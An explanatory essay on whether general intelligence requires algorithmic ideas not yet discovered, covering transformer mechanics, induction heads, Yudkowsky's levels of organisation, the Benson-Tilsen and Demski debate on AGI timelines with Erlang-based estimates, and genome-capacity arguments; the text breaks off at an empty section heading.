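# Missing architectures and algorithms for the high-level structure of general intelligence

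## Architecture, learning algorithm, learned structure and dynamics

General intelligence might need only what can arise in the kinds of AI system engineers already know how to build, given enough data, computing power and training, or it might depend on a principle for organising thought that nobody has yet discovered.

"General intelligence" has many definitions. Here it means the ability to work out new fields of knowledge at least as well as people do, and "strong AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) means a machine with that ability. People who think humanity already has enough ideas to make AGI usually hold some form of the scaling hypothesis. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), which rejects the hypothesis, states it as the proposition that bigger models, more data and more computation, "perhaps in combination with architectural refinements", will yield systems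 approaching general intelligence. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen claims, "though not super strongly", that humanity does not yet have enough ideas to make AGI. He defines AGI similarly, as a thing that affects the world by the route humanity took, which is to figure out how to figure things out and then apply that skill widely.

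These positions are hard to weigh against each other unless we know what kind of thing might be missing. Someone who claims that an "algorithm" is missing may mean a new network architecture, a new training rule, or an organisation of knowledge that no training run has yet produced. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

### How a language model works

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. A large language model has billions of weights. They start out random, so the model's first outputs are noise.

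To train the network, engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. Gradient descent then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, write the rule as

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t \nabla L(W_t; x_t)$$

where $W_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $x_t$ for the piece of data, $L$ for the loss and $\eta_t$ for the size of the step. The rule contains nothing about language, pictures or concepts.

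The transformer is the network design behind current language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and revises those lists in a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's list, compares the query with the keys of the current and earlier positions, and brings in the values from the positions that match best. The other part is a small feedforward network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token.

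The architecture of a system consists of its components, their connections and what each component computes, as set by the designers before training. In a transformer, this includes the number of layers, the number of attention heads in each layer, and the comparison of queries with keys. The learning algorithm is the procedure that changes the system's adjustable values in response to data or experience. For transformers, it is a variant of gradient descent. Engineers can change the architecture or the learning algorithm and keep the other. For example, gradient descent also trains networks that have no attention layers.

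In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous amount of text, and the loss is high wherever it gave the true next token a low probability. Most current systems are then trained with reinforcement learning, which requires no correct answer to copy. The model makes attempts, a grader assigns each a reward, and the algorithm makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. For example, in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) had a 9-billion-parameter model make sixteen parallel attempts at a task, compared each attempt's reward with the average of the sixteen, and adjusted a small set of added weights in favour of the attempts that beat the average. This adjustment is still a form of gradient descent, but the error signal comes from the rewards instead of the true next token.

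### The induction head

Trained transformers are good at continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text, although neither their architecture nor their learning algorithm specifies how to do this. Researchers have traced part of this ability to a learned circuit of two attention heads.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, then at the next A the head attends to B and raises the probability that the model outputs B. First, a head in an earlier layer copies some information about each token into the position after it, so B's position records that A came before it. The induction head, in a later layer, then matches the current A to that record, attends to B's position, and copies B to the output. This works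 for any A and B. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the circuit uses a general procedure for looking back in the text rather than a stored link between particular tokens, such as "Michael" and "Jordan".

Olsson and colleagues demonstrate the effect with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Once the circuit had formed, their model became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared several times. It also became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", since "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

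Induction heads are regular attention heads that acquire their behaviour during standard training, as Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) stress in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They studied a simplified two-layer transformer with $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of the vectors that represent items. Under idealised conditions (all weights start at zero, and each step uses the entire data distribution), they proved that gradient descent keeps the weights within a 19-dimensional subspace, however large the model. In their experiments, three of the 19 dimensions made up the whole circuit. The value along one makes each label attend to the item before it, the value along another makes the query attend to the right label, and the value along the third sends that label to the output. When the researchers allowed only those three values to change, the circuit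 formed in much the same way, if anything slightly faster.

This is learned structure: organisation that training creates inside an architecture and that no designer specified.

The architecture still matters, because it limits what training can find. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In the models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. At the same time, these models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which is called in-context learning because the weights do not change while it happens. One-layer models showed neither change, because they have no earlier layer to record which token came before each one. The researchers then altered the architecture slightly, letting each head blend the current token's key with the previous token's key in a proportion set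 by one trainable number. With that change, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models too.

That small experiment is relevant to the question of missing ideas. A system can lack a structure because its architecture can't support it, or because training never produces it even though the architecture could support it. The system's outward behavior may be the same in both cases.

The role of induction heads in large models is less certain. Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence for small models but mostly correlational evidence for large ones, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes the mechanism as more complex in models with more layers. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled heads in twelve models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They found that learning a task from a few examples in the prompt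 depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples illustrate. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads did about as little damage as removing heads at random. Part of the conflict arises because Olsson and colleagues measured how far the loss falls between the 50th and the 500th token rather than success on tasks. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads earlier in training, while none changed the other way. The induction head is therefore a clear example of learned structure and probably a precursor to other structure, but it is unlikely to be the main mechanism behind learning from examples in large models.

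### High-level structure and dynamics

An induction head is also much lower-level than a plan or a theory. High-level structure is organisation above single operations. It includes concepts that a system can reuse in new combinations, a world model (an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions), goals with subgoals, and control over what the system thinks about next.

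High-level structure can be built in or learned. A programmer can write a planner into the architecture, but training might also produce something that works as a planner in a network whose designers never included one. Much of the dispute about scaling is over whether training produces such planners and how good they are. Some authors use the word "structure" far more broadly. Benson-Tilsen's *Structure, creativity, and novelty* treats the statement that understanding implies some kind of structure as a trivial claim or a definition. In that sense, nobody could deny that a general intelligence needs structure, and the disagreement is only about what produces it.

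Dynamics means how a system's state and knowledge change over time. Within one problem, a language model's state is the text so far and the numbers the network computes from it. Over a lifetime, knowledge changes only if something lasting changes, and the weights of most language models stay fixed after release. Behrouz and colleagues compare this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new long-term ones. An induction head, for example, can pick up an unfamiliar name from the current text but does not retain it once that text is gone.

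### Three hard cases

Current models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is state, so it belongs to the dynamics within one problem. The loop that feeds each new token back in as input is architecture, and it lets the model perform more sequential steps than it has layers. The habit of writing useful steps, such as splitting a problem or going back to check a result, is learned structure because it comes from pretraining and reinforcement learning. The habit is arguably high-level structure, because it governs what the model works on next. People often disagree about chains of thought because sceptics focus on the loop, which is simple and old, while enthusiasts focus on the backtracking. Systems normally discard the text afterwards, as *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes, but some methods turn it into small lasting memories,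 which makes it part of the system's dynamics over a lifetime as well.

An agent program with a memory file calls a language model repeatedly, carries out the actions that the model writes, and stores notes that it puts back into the model's input on later tasks. The program is architecture, at least of the larger system, but whether the notes count as learned depends on what "the system" means. If it means the network alone, the system has learned nothing, because no weights have changed. If it means the network, program and file together, then the file holds adjustable values, the rule for adding and deleting notes is a learning algorithm, and the system learns on every task.

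Published definitions differ on this point. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) counts a system as learning during use when it writes information back "through writable states or parameter updates", which includes the file. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) uses a narrower test. The experimenters train a model on twenty facts, one after another, then ask about them without putting the facts in the prompt, so any effect of the training must be in the weights. A model that has the fact in its prompt serves only as a comparison.

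There is some evidence for the broad reading. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a model with frozen weights the transcripts of its own earlier attempts at related tasks. They used 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database, and scored each task before the model could learn from it. With the best policy for choosing transcripts, average success rose from 28.8% to 49.4%. Adding reinforcement learning to that policy raised it to 51.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from stored text, at least for one fairly small model over a few dozen tasks per environment. Agents with transcripts looked things up less often, but they also frequently skipped inspecting and verifying the current task, and the weight updates helped restore those habits. This is consistent with the text supplying facts about the environment and the weights governing how the model uses them,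 though the researchers only suggest this interpretation.

A network that changes some of its own weights during use is the hardest case. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, built one from an ordinary transformer. In the feedforward blocks they freeze two of the three weight matrices and let the last one change as text comes in. After each chunk of text the system applies the update

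$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, V^{\top} Z$$

where $Z$ holds the block's internal activations over the chunk and $V$ carries information about the tokens that came next. The effect is to store in the weights what followed what.

Feng and colleagues analyse the weight update on the induction task, in which a token $k$ is followed immediately by $v$ and later appears again. They assume that the vectors for different tokens are almost at right angles and that the two occurrences of $k$ produce similar activations. Then one update raises the expected score of $v$ by at least $\eta\, c^2 a$, where $c^2$ is a lower bound on the squared length of a token vector and $a$ measures the similarity of the two activations. The expected scores of all other tokens barely change. A network can thus continue a repeated pattern without any induction head. In this design people wrote the update rule and the weights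 themselves store the pair, whereas in an ordinary transformer training produces the induction circuit and the weights stay fixed while it runs.

The update rule fits two definitions at once. It is part of the plan that the designers fixed before training, which makes it architecture, and it changes adjustable values in response to data, which makes it a learning algorithm. Behrouz and colleagues think that this overlap is general. They take linear attention, a simplified relative of the transformer's attention, which keeps a matrix $M$ and updates it by

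$$M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

and they show that this is one step of gradient descent, with step size 1, on the loss $-\langle M k_t, v_t\rangle$, which is low when $M$ sends the key towards its value. From cases like this they argue that architecture and learning algorithm are the same concept at different levels of a system, and that the useful question about any component is how often it updates. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* likewise describes the old divide between training and use as dissolving into "a continuum of update timescales".

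The algebra is correct, and the redescription is useful to people who design such systems. It is less useful for deciding whether ideas are missing, because a designer still has to choose the update rule at each level, and ordinary gradient descent on the weights does not make that choice. If general intelligence needs an update rule that nobody has written, that rule is missing whether it is called part of the architecture or part of the learning algorithm.

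### Yudkowsky's five levels

The description above only lists examples of high-level structure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made an early attempt to be more specific in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He proposed that deliberate thinking requires five levels, each built on the one below.

The lowest level is code, or neural circuitry in people. The next level, sensory modalities such as sight and hearing, adds the detection of features. He hypothesizes that modalities also run in reverse, so that a mind can construct images as well as perceive them. The visual cortex deals with edges, shading and motion, but has no built-in knowledge of butterflies. Concepts add what the mind has learned. A mind abstracts a similarity from a group of experiences, stores it, and can then recognise it in a new image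 or impose it on one. For example, a person who has the concept "red" can imagine red grass. Thoughts add combination. A thought is a structure of concepts, typically a sentence, that the mind assembles for one occasion and does not keep as a building block. Deliberation adds order among thoughts, in sequences that explain, predict, plan or design in pursuit of a goal.

Yudkowsky gives the example of picturing a triangular light bulb, which he did in what he estimates was less than a second, getting a pyramid with smoothed edges. Some process had to pick out shape as the relevant part of "triangular", turn a flat figure into a solid one, register that sharp glass cuts, and round off the edges, and almost none of this was open to introspection. He offers the example as an illustration, not as evidence. He uses it to criticize the AI programs of earlier decades, in which "light bulb" was a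 bare symbol linked to other symbols, with no inner detail for such a process to work on. He writes that if he had to name the single most debilitating mistake in AI, it would be building a high-level process without the layers underneath. He compares this to a team that does not know how addition works and tries to store every sum of two 32-bit numbers in a table, which would need eighteen billion billion entries.

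Yudkowsky's levels map fairly well onto the terms defined here. Modalities are mostly hardwired and so belong to architecture. Concepts are learned structure. Thoughts are dynamics within one problem, and his description of them fits a written chain of thought surprisingly well. He warns that equating modalities with what is hardwired, concepts with what is learned, and thoughts with what is invented sometimes fails.

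He does not provide a learning algorithm for concepts. He says a constructive account would need a description of how a concept recognises and alters images, a representation rich enough for concepts to combine, and a computationally feasible way to abstract new concepts from experience. Solving all three together seems to him much harder than the combined difficulty of solving each alone. He also does not treat the five levels as a recipe ("It must be the right five layers"), and he blames AI's earlier failures on the search for a single essence of intelligence.

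Transformers don't fit this account well. Their designers specified no concepts and no level of thoughts, and neural networks now learn even the feature detectors that engineers used to build by hand. In 2002 Yudkowsky counted neural networks among the stand-alone tools, trainable on any problem with "a sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power". This means roughly any problem where small improvements lead to a solution before the computing budget runs out. That budget has grown enormously since then, and nobody has shown where the set of such problems ends.

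## The argument that essential algorithms are still missing

Benson-Tilsen's argument starts from this uncertainty about how far current methods reach. He first set it out in July 2023, in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. Two years later he defended it in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a long written exchange with Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher. Demski began the exchange believing that AI able to improve itself without limit had roughly an even chance of arriving by 2029. Partway through, Benson-Tilsen reduced his own view to a short list, which amounts to this:

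1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. Matter does not embody those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel doesn't happen to be a bridge.
3. There is no strong body of evidence that people already have all or most of the ideas.
4. So nobody should be confident about when general intelligence will arrive, and a forecast should spread its probability over many decades.

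Demski accepts the first two premises, though he expects the ideas to be much easier to find. He rejects Benson-Tilsen's inference, directly from those premises, that general intelligence is probably a long way off. He says the same reasoning would show that bridges are a long way off even when engineers are trying to build one. Benson-Tilsen grants that bridges are far more likely when people are trying to build them. But he thinks you can't predict the date of the first bridge to within a few years unless you know what building it would take and how much of that is still unsolved. Most of the argument therefore depends on the third premise.

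### What counts as an idea

Benson-Tilsen's examples of significant ideas are gradient descent, recombination, probability distributions, universal computation, search and world-optimization. These are much bigger ideas than an induction head or a new kind of attention layer. In the 2023 post he says that progress on them depends on "great natural philosophers" and that many of the insights have to come one after another. In the dialogue he says that most people never have such an idea and a lucky person has one.

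He expects the missing ideas to be abstract, for example about how learning and feedback fit together, rather than facts about vision or language. He therefore sees no conflict with the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods which exploit more computation beat hand-coded knowledge, because someone still has to come up with those methods.

His main thesis is only that humanity will first make AGI by combining some set of significant ideas, which could be true even if we already had all of them. He claims separately, and more tentatively, that we still lack some.

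When Demski asked where the belief in a large, hard problem came from, Benson-Tilsen answered that "fundamentally it's priors". He argued by analogy that piling up scrap steel doesn't produce a standing bridge, and that a big enough vat of amino acids doesn't come alive. He also believes that evolution found many algorithmic ideas through a very long and rich search. The bridge comparison makes it plausible that general intelligence needs some ideas, but it doesn't indicate how many or how hard they are.

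Demski thinks the history of engineering points to easier ideas. In his experience, a programmer can often make an algorithm ten or a hundred times faster by fixing several small things. He also suspects that AI has had plenty of ideas and too little labour to try them, since a professor's plan for a complete cognitive system might take graduate students thirty years to build. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, provides some support for his view. According to the report, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, largely through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. However, this measures how little computation systems need to do what earlier systems already did. Small changes might account for nearly all of that progress even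 if new abilities needed something bigger.

### "No blockers" and "we just need X"

Benson-Tilsen's 2023 post responds to a claim he often hears, that researchers have now removed the blockers between current systems and AGI, so AGI could come at any time. He argues that this would make sense from someone who had a design for AGI and was waiting for one part, but that most people who say it have no design and don't think they need one. He compares AGI to a bridge, which won't hold weight unless someone engineers it to, even if nothing blocks it from doing so.

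Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gave animal breeding as an example of something that succeeds unless something stops it. Breeders get results while understanding almost nothing about what happens inside the animal. Benson-Tilsen answers that breeders select from a stock of genomes that evolution has already optimised, and AI researchers have no comparable stock of minds. He would expect AGI substantially sooner if researchers were mutating and remixing emulations of whole human brains.

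Another version of the intuition is that so many people are working on the problem that someone will succeed unless some strong blocker stops them all. He considers this "kind of true" as a claim about the future. When people use it to show that the necessary understanding already exists, he calls it an accounting mistake, because the argument relies on other people's future discoveries to conclude that no more are needed.

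A similar argument is "We just need X." His examples of X include memory, self-play, continual learning, curricula, and AI systems that do AI research. The bridge reply applies here too, and he adds that a published method that is a kind of X usually has only a small part of the power people had in mind when they named X. For example, AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. Evolution and children also use something like self-play, but he thinks theirs is much richer and contains more structural ideas than an agent playing a copy of itself.

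A commenter on the dialogue argued that language models lacked little besides long-term memory and continual learning. People reach big insights by building on small ones, the commenter said, and a model that forgets its small insights can't build on them. Benson-Tilsen objected that many true descriptions of the brain don't explain how to build intelligence. Neurons do keep updating, but they also implement a Turing machine, and nobody would conclude that every Turing machine is intelligent. The objection is right, but the commenter had also described how memory could lead to big insights, which is more than saying "we just need X". That account could still be wrong, because a system might remember all its small insights but have no good way of producing them.

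### Whether the ideas are already here

A weakness in the reply to Kokotajlo is that language models do start from optimised material, because they learn from text that people wrote. If that text contains enough traces of how people think, training might recover the missing algorithms without anyone having to understand them.

Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would be a crux but sees no reason to believe it. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and, with rare exceptions such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, don't describe the false starts and discarded combinations of ideas that came before. They couldn't describe most of them if they tried. Demski accepts that text is a poor record of thought, but he expects reinforcement learning on long chains of thought to make up for some of this. He argues that a model that keeps getting better at proving theorems will eventually have to invent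 abstractions for the problem it is working on.

His most direct evidence against the third premise is that he can talk to his computer as he would to a person. Benson-Tilsen says people rightly concluded from this that language models are surprisingly general, but should also have concluded that conversation requires less general intelligence than everyone thought. When a person says sensible things about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, we can infer that they would recognise the same structures in a new setting. He thinks we can't infer this about language models. In a later review of his post, he compared them to search engines, which would look like brilliant poets to anyone who didn't know that people had written the poems.

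He gives three signs that something is missing. Models do poorly on truly novel tasks, they need far more data than people do, and they can't do many things that a person with the same knowledge could do. Demski agreed that all three described the models of mid-2025, but he doubted that these limitations were fundamental.

On data, Demski cites the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person learns from. With some architectural changes and repeated passes over the data, transformers reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Benson-Tilsen replied, correctly, that this is much worse than current models. The result counts against the view, which Demski says he once found plausible, that transformers cannot learn language from so little data, but GPT-2 is far less capable than a scientist.

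The first sign is much weaker than it was. In 2025 Demski reported that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a hidden basic error, often because it assumed what it was supposed to prove. A year later, Genewein and colleagues listed results that frontier models had already produced, though at great expense, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many written in a formal language that a computer can check.

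Benson-Tilsen's own prediction was narrower. He said that within a few years, language models probably wouldn't come up with many mathematical concepts on their own that were as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, or match current performance with 300 times less data. (He later said that 1,000 or 3,000 times would have been closer to what he meant.) A proof can be new without introducing any concept that other mathematicians want to use, so the manuscripts don't show whether he was wrong. But they make it harder to claim that there is little evidence for his side and none for the other.

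Benson-Tilsen has had trouble devising a test for "new concepts". In the comments on his post, he suggested removing every mention of angular momentum from a model's training data, then checking whether the model could learn to reason about it from a few examples. Nick Tarleton, a commenter, said he would expect a near-future reasoning model to notice the relevant quantity for itself. Benson-Tilsen then decided that his own example was confused. Physicists had worked on angular momentum long before anyone made the cross product explicit, so it wasn't clear which ideas to remove.

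He also distrusts benchmarks in general, because they favour short tasks with clear success criteria. This leaves him open to Demski's worry that "creativity" will always mean whatever AI can't do yet. He has said he would change his mind considerably if a model produced new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, at a similar rate, in a field that needs them.

Success on long practical tasks would sway Benson-Tilsen much less. One commenter on the dialogue, who also doubted short timelines, said that competent agents would change his mind, and set his threshold at realistic software tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that the task length at which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded half the time was at least 16 hours, though METR's tasks may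 be tidier than the ones the commenter had in mind. Benson-Tilsen had already replied that he wouldn't be very surprised if AI systems soon drove cars or managed vending machines, since further training could develop such skills from what models already partly understand.

### The whack-a-mole exchange

Mateusz Bagiński, who attended a live discussion between Benson-Tilsen and Demski, noticed that it resembled a familiar debate about AI safety. In that debate, an optimist proposes a fix for each danger a pessimist names, and the pessimist eventually says that the optimist should expect further dangers nobody has named. Similarly, Benson-Tilsen can name a shortcoming of language models and Demski can suggest a way around it, but fixes for known faults give no reason to think there are no others. Bagiński argued that to be confident of superintelligence soon, you would need an understanding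 of intelligence that covers the unknown faults as well.

Demski replied that the two cases differ in what happens after a failure. With a superintelligent AI, the first danger that people miss could kill them. Researchers who are trying to make AI more capable can try again, so for them it is "whack-a-mole with infinite retries". He added that they only need to fix enough faults for AI systems to take over much of the research.

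In the comments, Bagiński said that retries were irrelevant. He suspected that the faults have a common source, and that patching them one at a time is unlikely to remove it with the resources available before 2030, the date in dispute, though it might with unlimited time and resources. Demski answered that each patch strengthens the AI systems, which helps with the next one, and that researchers who keep fixing individual faults may come to see the pattern behind them.

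Bagiński is right about the date. Although unlimited retries make eventual success likely, the number of attempts needed is unknown. Retrying also helps only if researchers can tell that the last attempt failed. That is easy when a model gives a wrong answer to a short question, and much harder if the fault shows up only over months of original work. Benson-Tilsen makes the related point that developers do most of their experimenting with small training runs and short tasks, so they mostly learn about the faults visible in those.

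### How the date depends on the number of missing ideas

In the 2023 post Benson-Tilsen says that if he built a model of arrival dates, he might start from a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes how long it takes for $k$ events to happen one after another, when they come at random but at a constant average rate. If researchers find $\lambda$ ideas a year on average, the chance that they have all $k$ missing ideas within $t$ years is

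$$P(T \le t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{(\lambda t)^i}{i!}$$

The sum, multiplied by $e^{-\lambda t}$, is the chance that fewer than $k$ ideas have arrived. Suppose that one idea arrives every ten years on average. The chance that none arrives in ten years is about 37%, so if only one idea is missing, the chance of having it by then is 63%. The chance that exactly one arrives is also about 37%, so if two are missing, the chance of having both is 26%. The table gives the chance of having every missing idea within ten years for several rates.

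| Average time per idea | 1 missing | 2 missing | 3 missing | 5 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 39% | 9% | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| 10 years | 63% | 26% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 5 years | 86% | 59% | 32% | 5% |
| 2 years | 99% | 96% | 88% | 56% |

Nobody knows which row or column describes our situation. Benson-Tilsen writes that he has "almost no idea" how much more understanding AGI requires, except that we don't seem to have enough yet.

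The rate also depends on what counts as one idea. Demski points to two big changes in how companies train language models: learning from human ratings, which arrived with ChatGPT in November 2022, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which arrived in September 2024. That is about one change every two years. If AGI needed only two more changes of that size, the formula would give a 71% chance of both arriving within five years. If it needed two ideas of a kind that arrives once a decade, the chance would be 9%. Much of the disagreement between the two men is about how big the missing ideas are.

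The assumption that ideas come in sequence also matters a lot. If researchers could look for five missing ideas at the same time, each taking ten years on average, they would have about a 10% chance of finding all five within ten years, compared with 0.4% if they could start on each idea only after finding the previous one. Benson-Tilsen asserts that there are sequential bottlenecks but doesn't show that they exist.

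He proposes a mixture because he doesn't know $k$, the number of missing ideas. If we give equal weight to one, two, three and five missing ideas, and ideas are found at an average rate of one per decade, the chance of having them all within ten years is about 25%. More than nine-tenths of that chance comes from the cases with one or two missing ideas. Someone who knew that five were missing would have good reason to rule out AGI in the next decade. The wide spread in the fourth step comes mostly from not knowing $k$.

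In July 2023, Benson-Tilsen gave a 3–10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years or so, another 40–45% in the following 45 years or so, and a median around 2075. He warned that these figures were barely more than guesses, and in his later review he wrote, "I still basically think all of this". In July 2025 he put the chance that the work of OpenAI and similar companies would lead to AGI by 2030 at under 4%. In a comment on the dialogue, he gave his probability for 2030 as around 1% or 0.5%. Demski said 60% at one point but ended at about 30%.

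These early figures look more confident than Benson-Tilsen's argument allows. If no ideas are missing, only engineering remains, and with so much money going into AI, that might well take less than fifteen years. A 3–10% chance of AGI in that period would then imply at most about a 10% chance that we already have all the ideas. That is a strong view for someone who says he holds it only tentatively. The figures would fit his argument better if he expected the engineering to be slow, but he doesn't say so.

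A constant rate is also unrealistic. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on the 2023 post, argued that the field had recently acquired many new parts to experiment with, so unforeseen advances should be more frequent than usual for a few years, and less frequent after that if scaling stops producing new abilities. Demski similarly concentrates his probability before 2030 because companies can't keep increasing their spending on computation so fast for much longer. But he would give superintelligence by 2030 at most a 10% chance if the only change were bigger training runs, even with more than 500 times as much computation, so most of his 30% depends on new ideas as well.

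### Who else expects new ideas to be needed

Many researchers agree that something is missing, but they often have a smaller gap in mind than Benson-Tilsen does. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question did not distinguish between needing a modest change in training and needing a discovery on the scale of gradient descent, and the respondents answered before the results of 2026.

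Genewein and colleagues do make that distinction. They report a "relatively broad consensus" that today's recipe of pretraining a transformer, fine-tuning it and then freezing its weights won't reach human-level AGI. But they say researchers are trying to add ingredients such as working memory, continual learning and better training for agents. They call these evolutions of the current paradigm, and say that some of them will be necessary. They reserve "paradigm shift" for changes such as completely new architectures or optimisation procedures, which they consider almost impossible to predict. Their missing ingredients are much the same as Benson-Tilsen's examples of X in "we just need X", so the consensus they describe supports the claim that current systems are incomplete, but gives little support to the claim that the missing ideas are deep.

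Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that developers should scale current systems as far as they can, but he suspected one or two more breakthroughs would be needed. In the table's terms, that is a small $k$. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. He thinks models generalise far worse than people do, and he expected a system that learns like a person in 5 to 20 years. Like Benson-Tilsen, he believes something basic is missing, but he expects people to find it much sooner.

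Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models lack world models, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human review. He has proposed an architecture that learns abstract representations by observing the world instead of predicting tokens. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer. In September 2026 the magazine Alliancy reported, in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, that he was still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues consider Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, more sceptical than LeCun because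 he doubts that deep learning can reach human-level AI at all.

Others deny that any large idea is missing. Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, commented on Benson-Tilsen's post that creativity is mostly combining concepts, and that current models already have nearly all the tools a moderately smart person uses to do it. He thinks they don't yet have enough persistence over long tasks or enough ability to notice when they are doing a shallow version of the work, and he expects more varied training to supply both. Benson-Tilsen replied that differences between people are a poor guide to what matters in intelligence, because nearly every child already has nearly all of what matters.

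The best-known optimist is Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Sarma and colleagues treat him as the clearest example of a "scaling maximalist", and report that in January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. He describes a loop in which models that are good at coding and research help produce the next generation of models. His forecast could hold even if some ideas are still missing, since the models could find them. Sarma and colleagues also describe the opposite view, that current systems can't make the conceptual leaps needed to invent the architectures that would replace them, so people would have to invent those architectures first.

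## What evolution and the brain show about how much must be discovered

People are the only known case of general intelligence, so they are the natural test of Benson-Tilsen's premise that it requires several algorithmic ideas. Evolution had to fit whatever ideas the human brain relies on into a genome, which can hold only a limited amount of information.

### How much the genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes.

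The neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares the genome's capacity with the size of the brain's wiring diagram. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons, each with more than a thousand synapses, which are connections to other neurons. Picking out one neuron among $10^{11}$ takes about 37 bits, so a list of where every synapse leads would need

$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

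or about 460 terabytes, even without the strength of each connection. That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Some simpler animals don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and as Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, point out, a table of all its possible connections needs about 90,000 bits, while its genome holds about 200 million.

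The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain and rules by which experience changes it. Such rules can be far shorter than a description of what they produce. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire up a grid of any size. The genome does not encode calculus or Portuguese, so the learning rules must be good enough for a brain to acquire both.

This bound is much too loose to show that the algorithm behind intelligence is simple, though people sometimes take it that way. At forty characters a line, 775 megabytes is enough for about nineteen million lines of computer code. Even a small share of that leaves room for a lot of ideas, and the brain gets only a share, because the same genes (roughly 20,000 that code for proteins, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024)) also have to specify the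 rest of the body.

Even a short algorithm may be hard to find. Three lines of code at forty characters each come to about 1,000 bits, and there are around $10^{301}$ possible strings of that length.

Engineers might also have to write down things that the genome leaves out. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) compares the genome not to a blueprint but to the compressed code inside an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes data through a narrow middle layer, then rebuilds it. In their comparison, evolution does the compressing and the embryo's cells do the rebuilding. The genome leaves much of the work to the chemistry of cells, just as a cake recipe doesn't have to explain the chemistry of baking. Mitchell and Cheney list how much it leaves as an open question. Most of that chemistry probably has nothing to do with thinking, but nobody knows which parts do.

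### Innate ability and the genomic bottleneck

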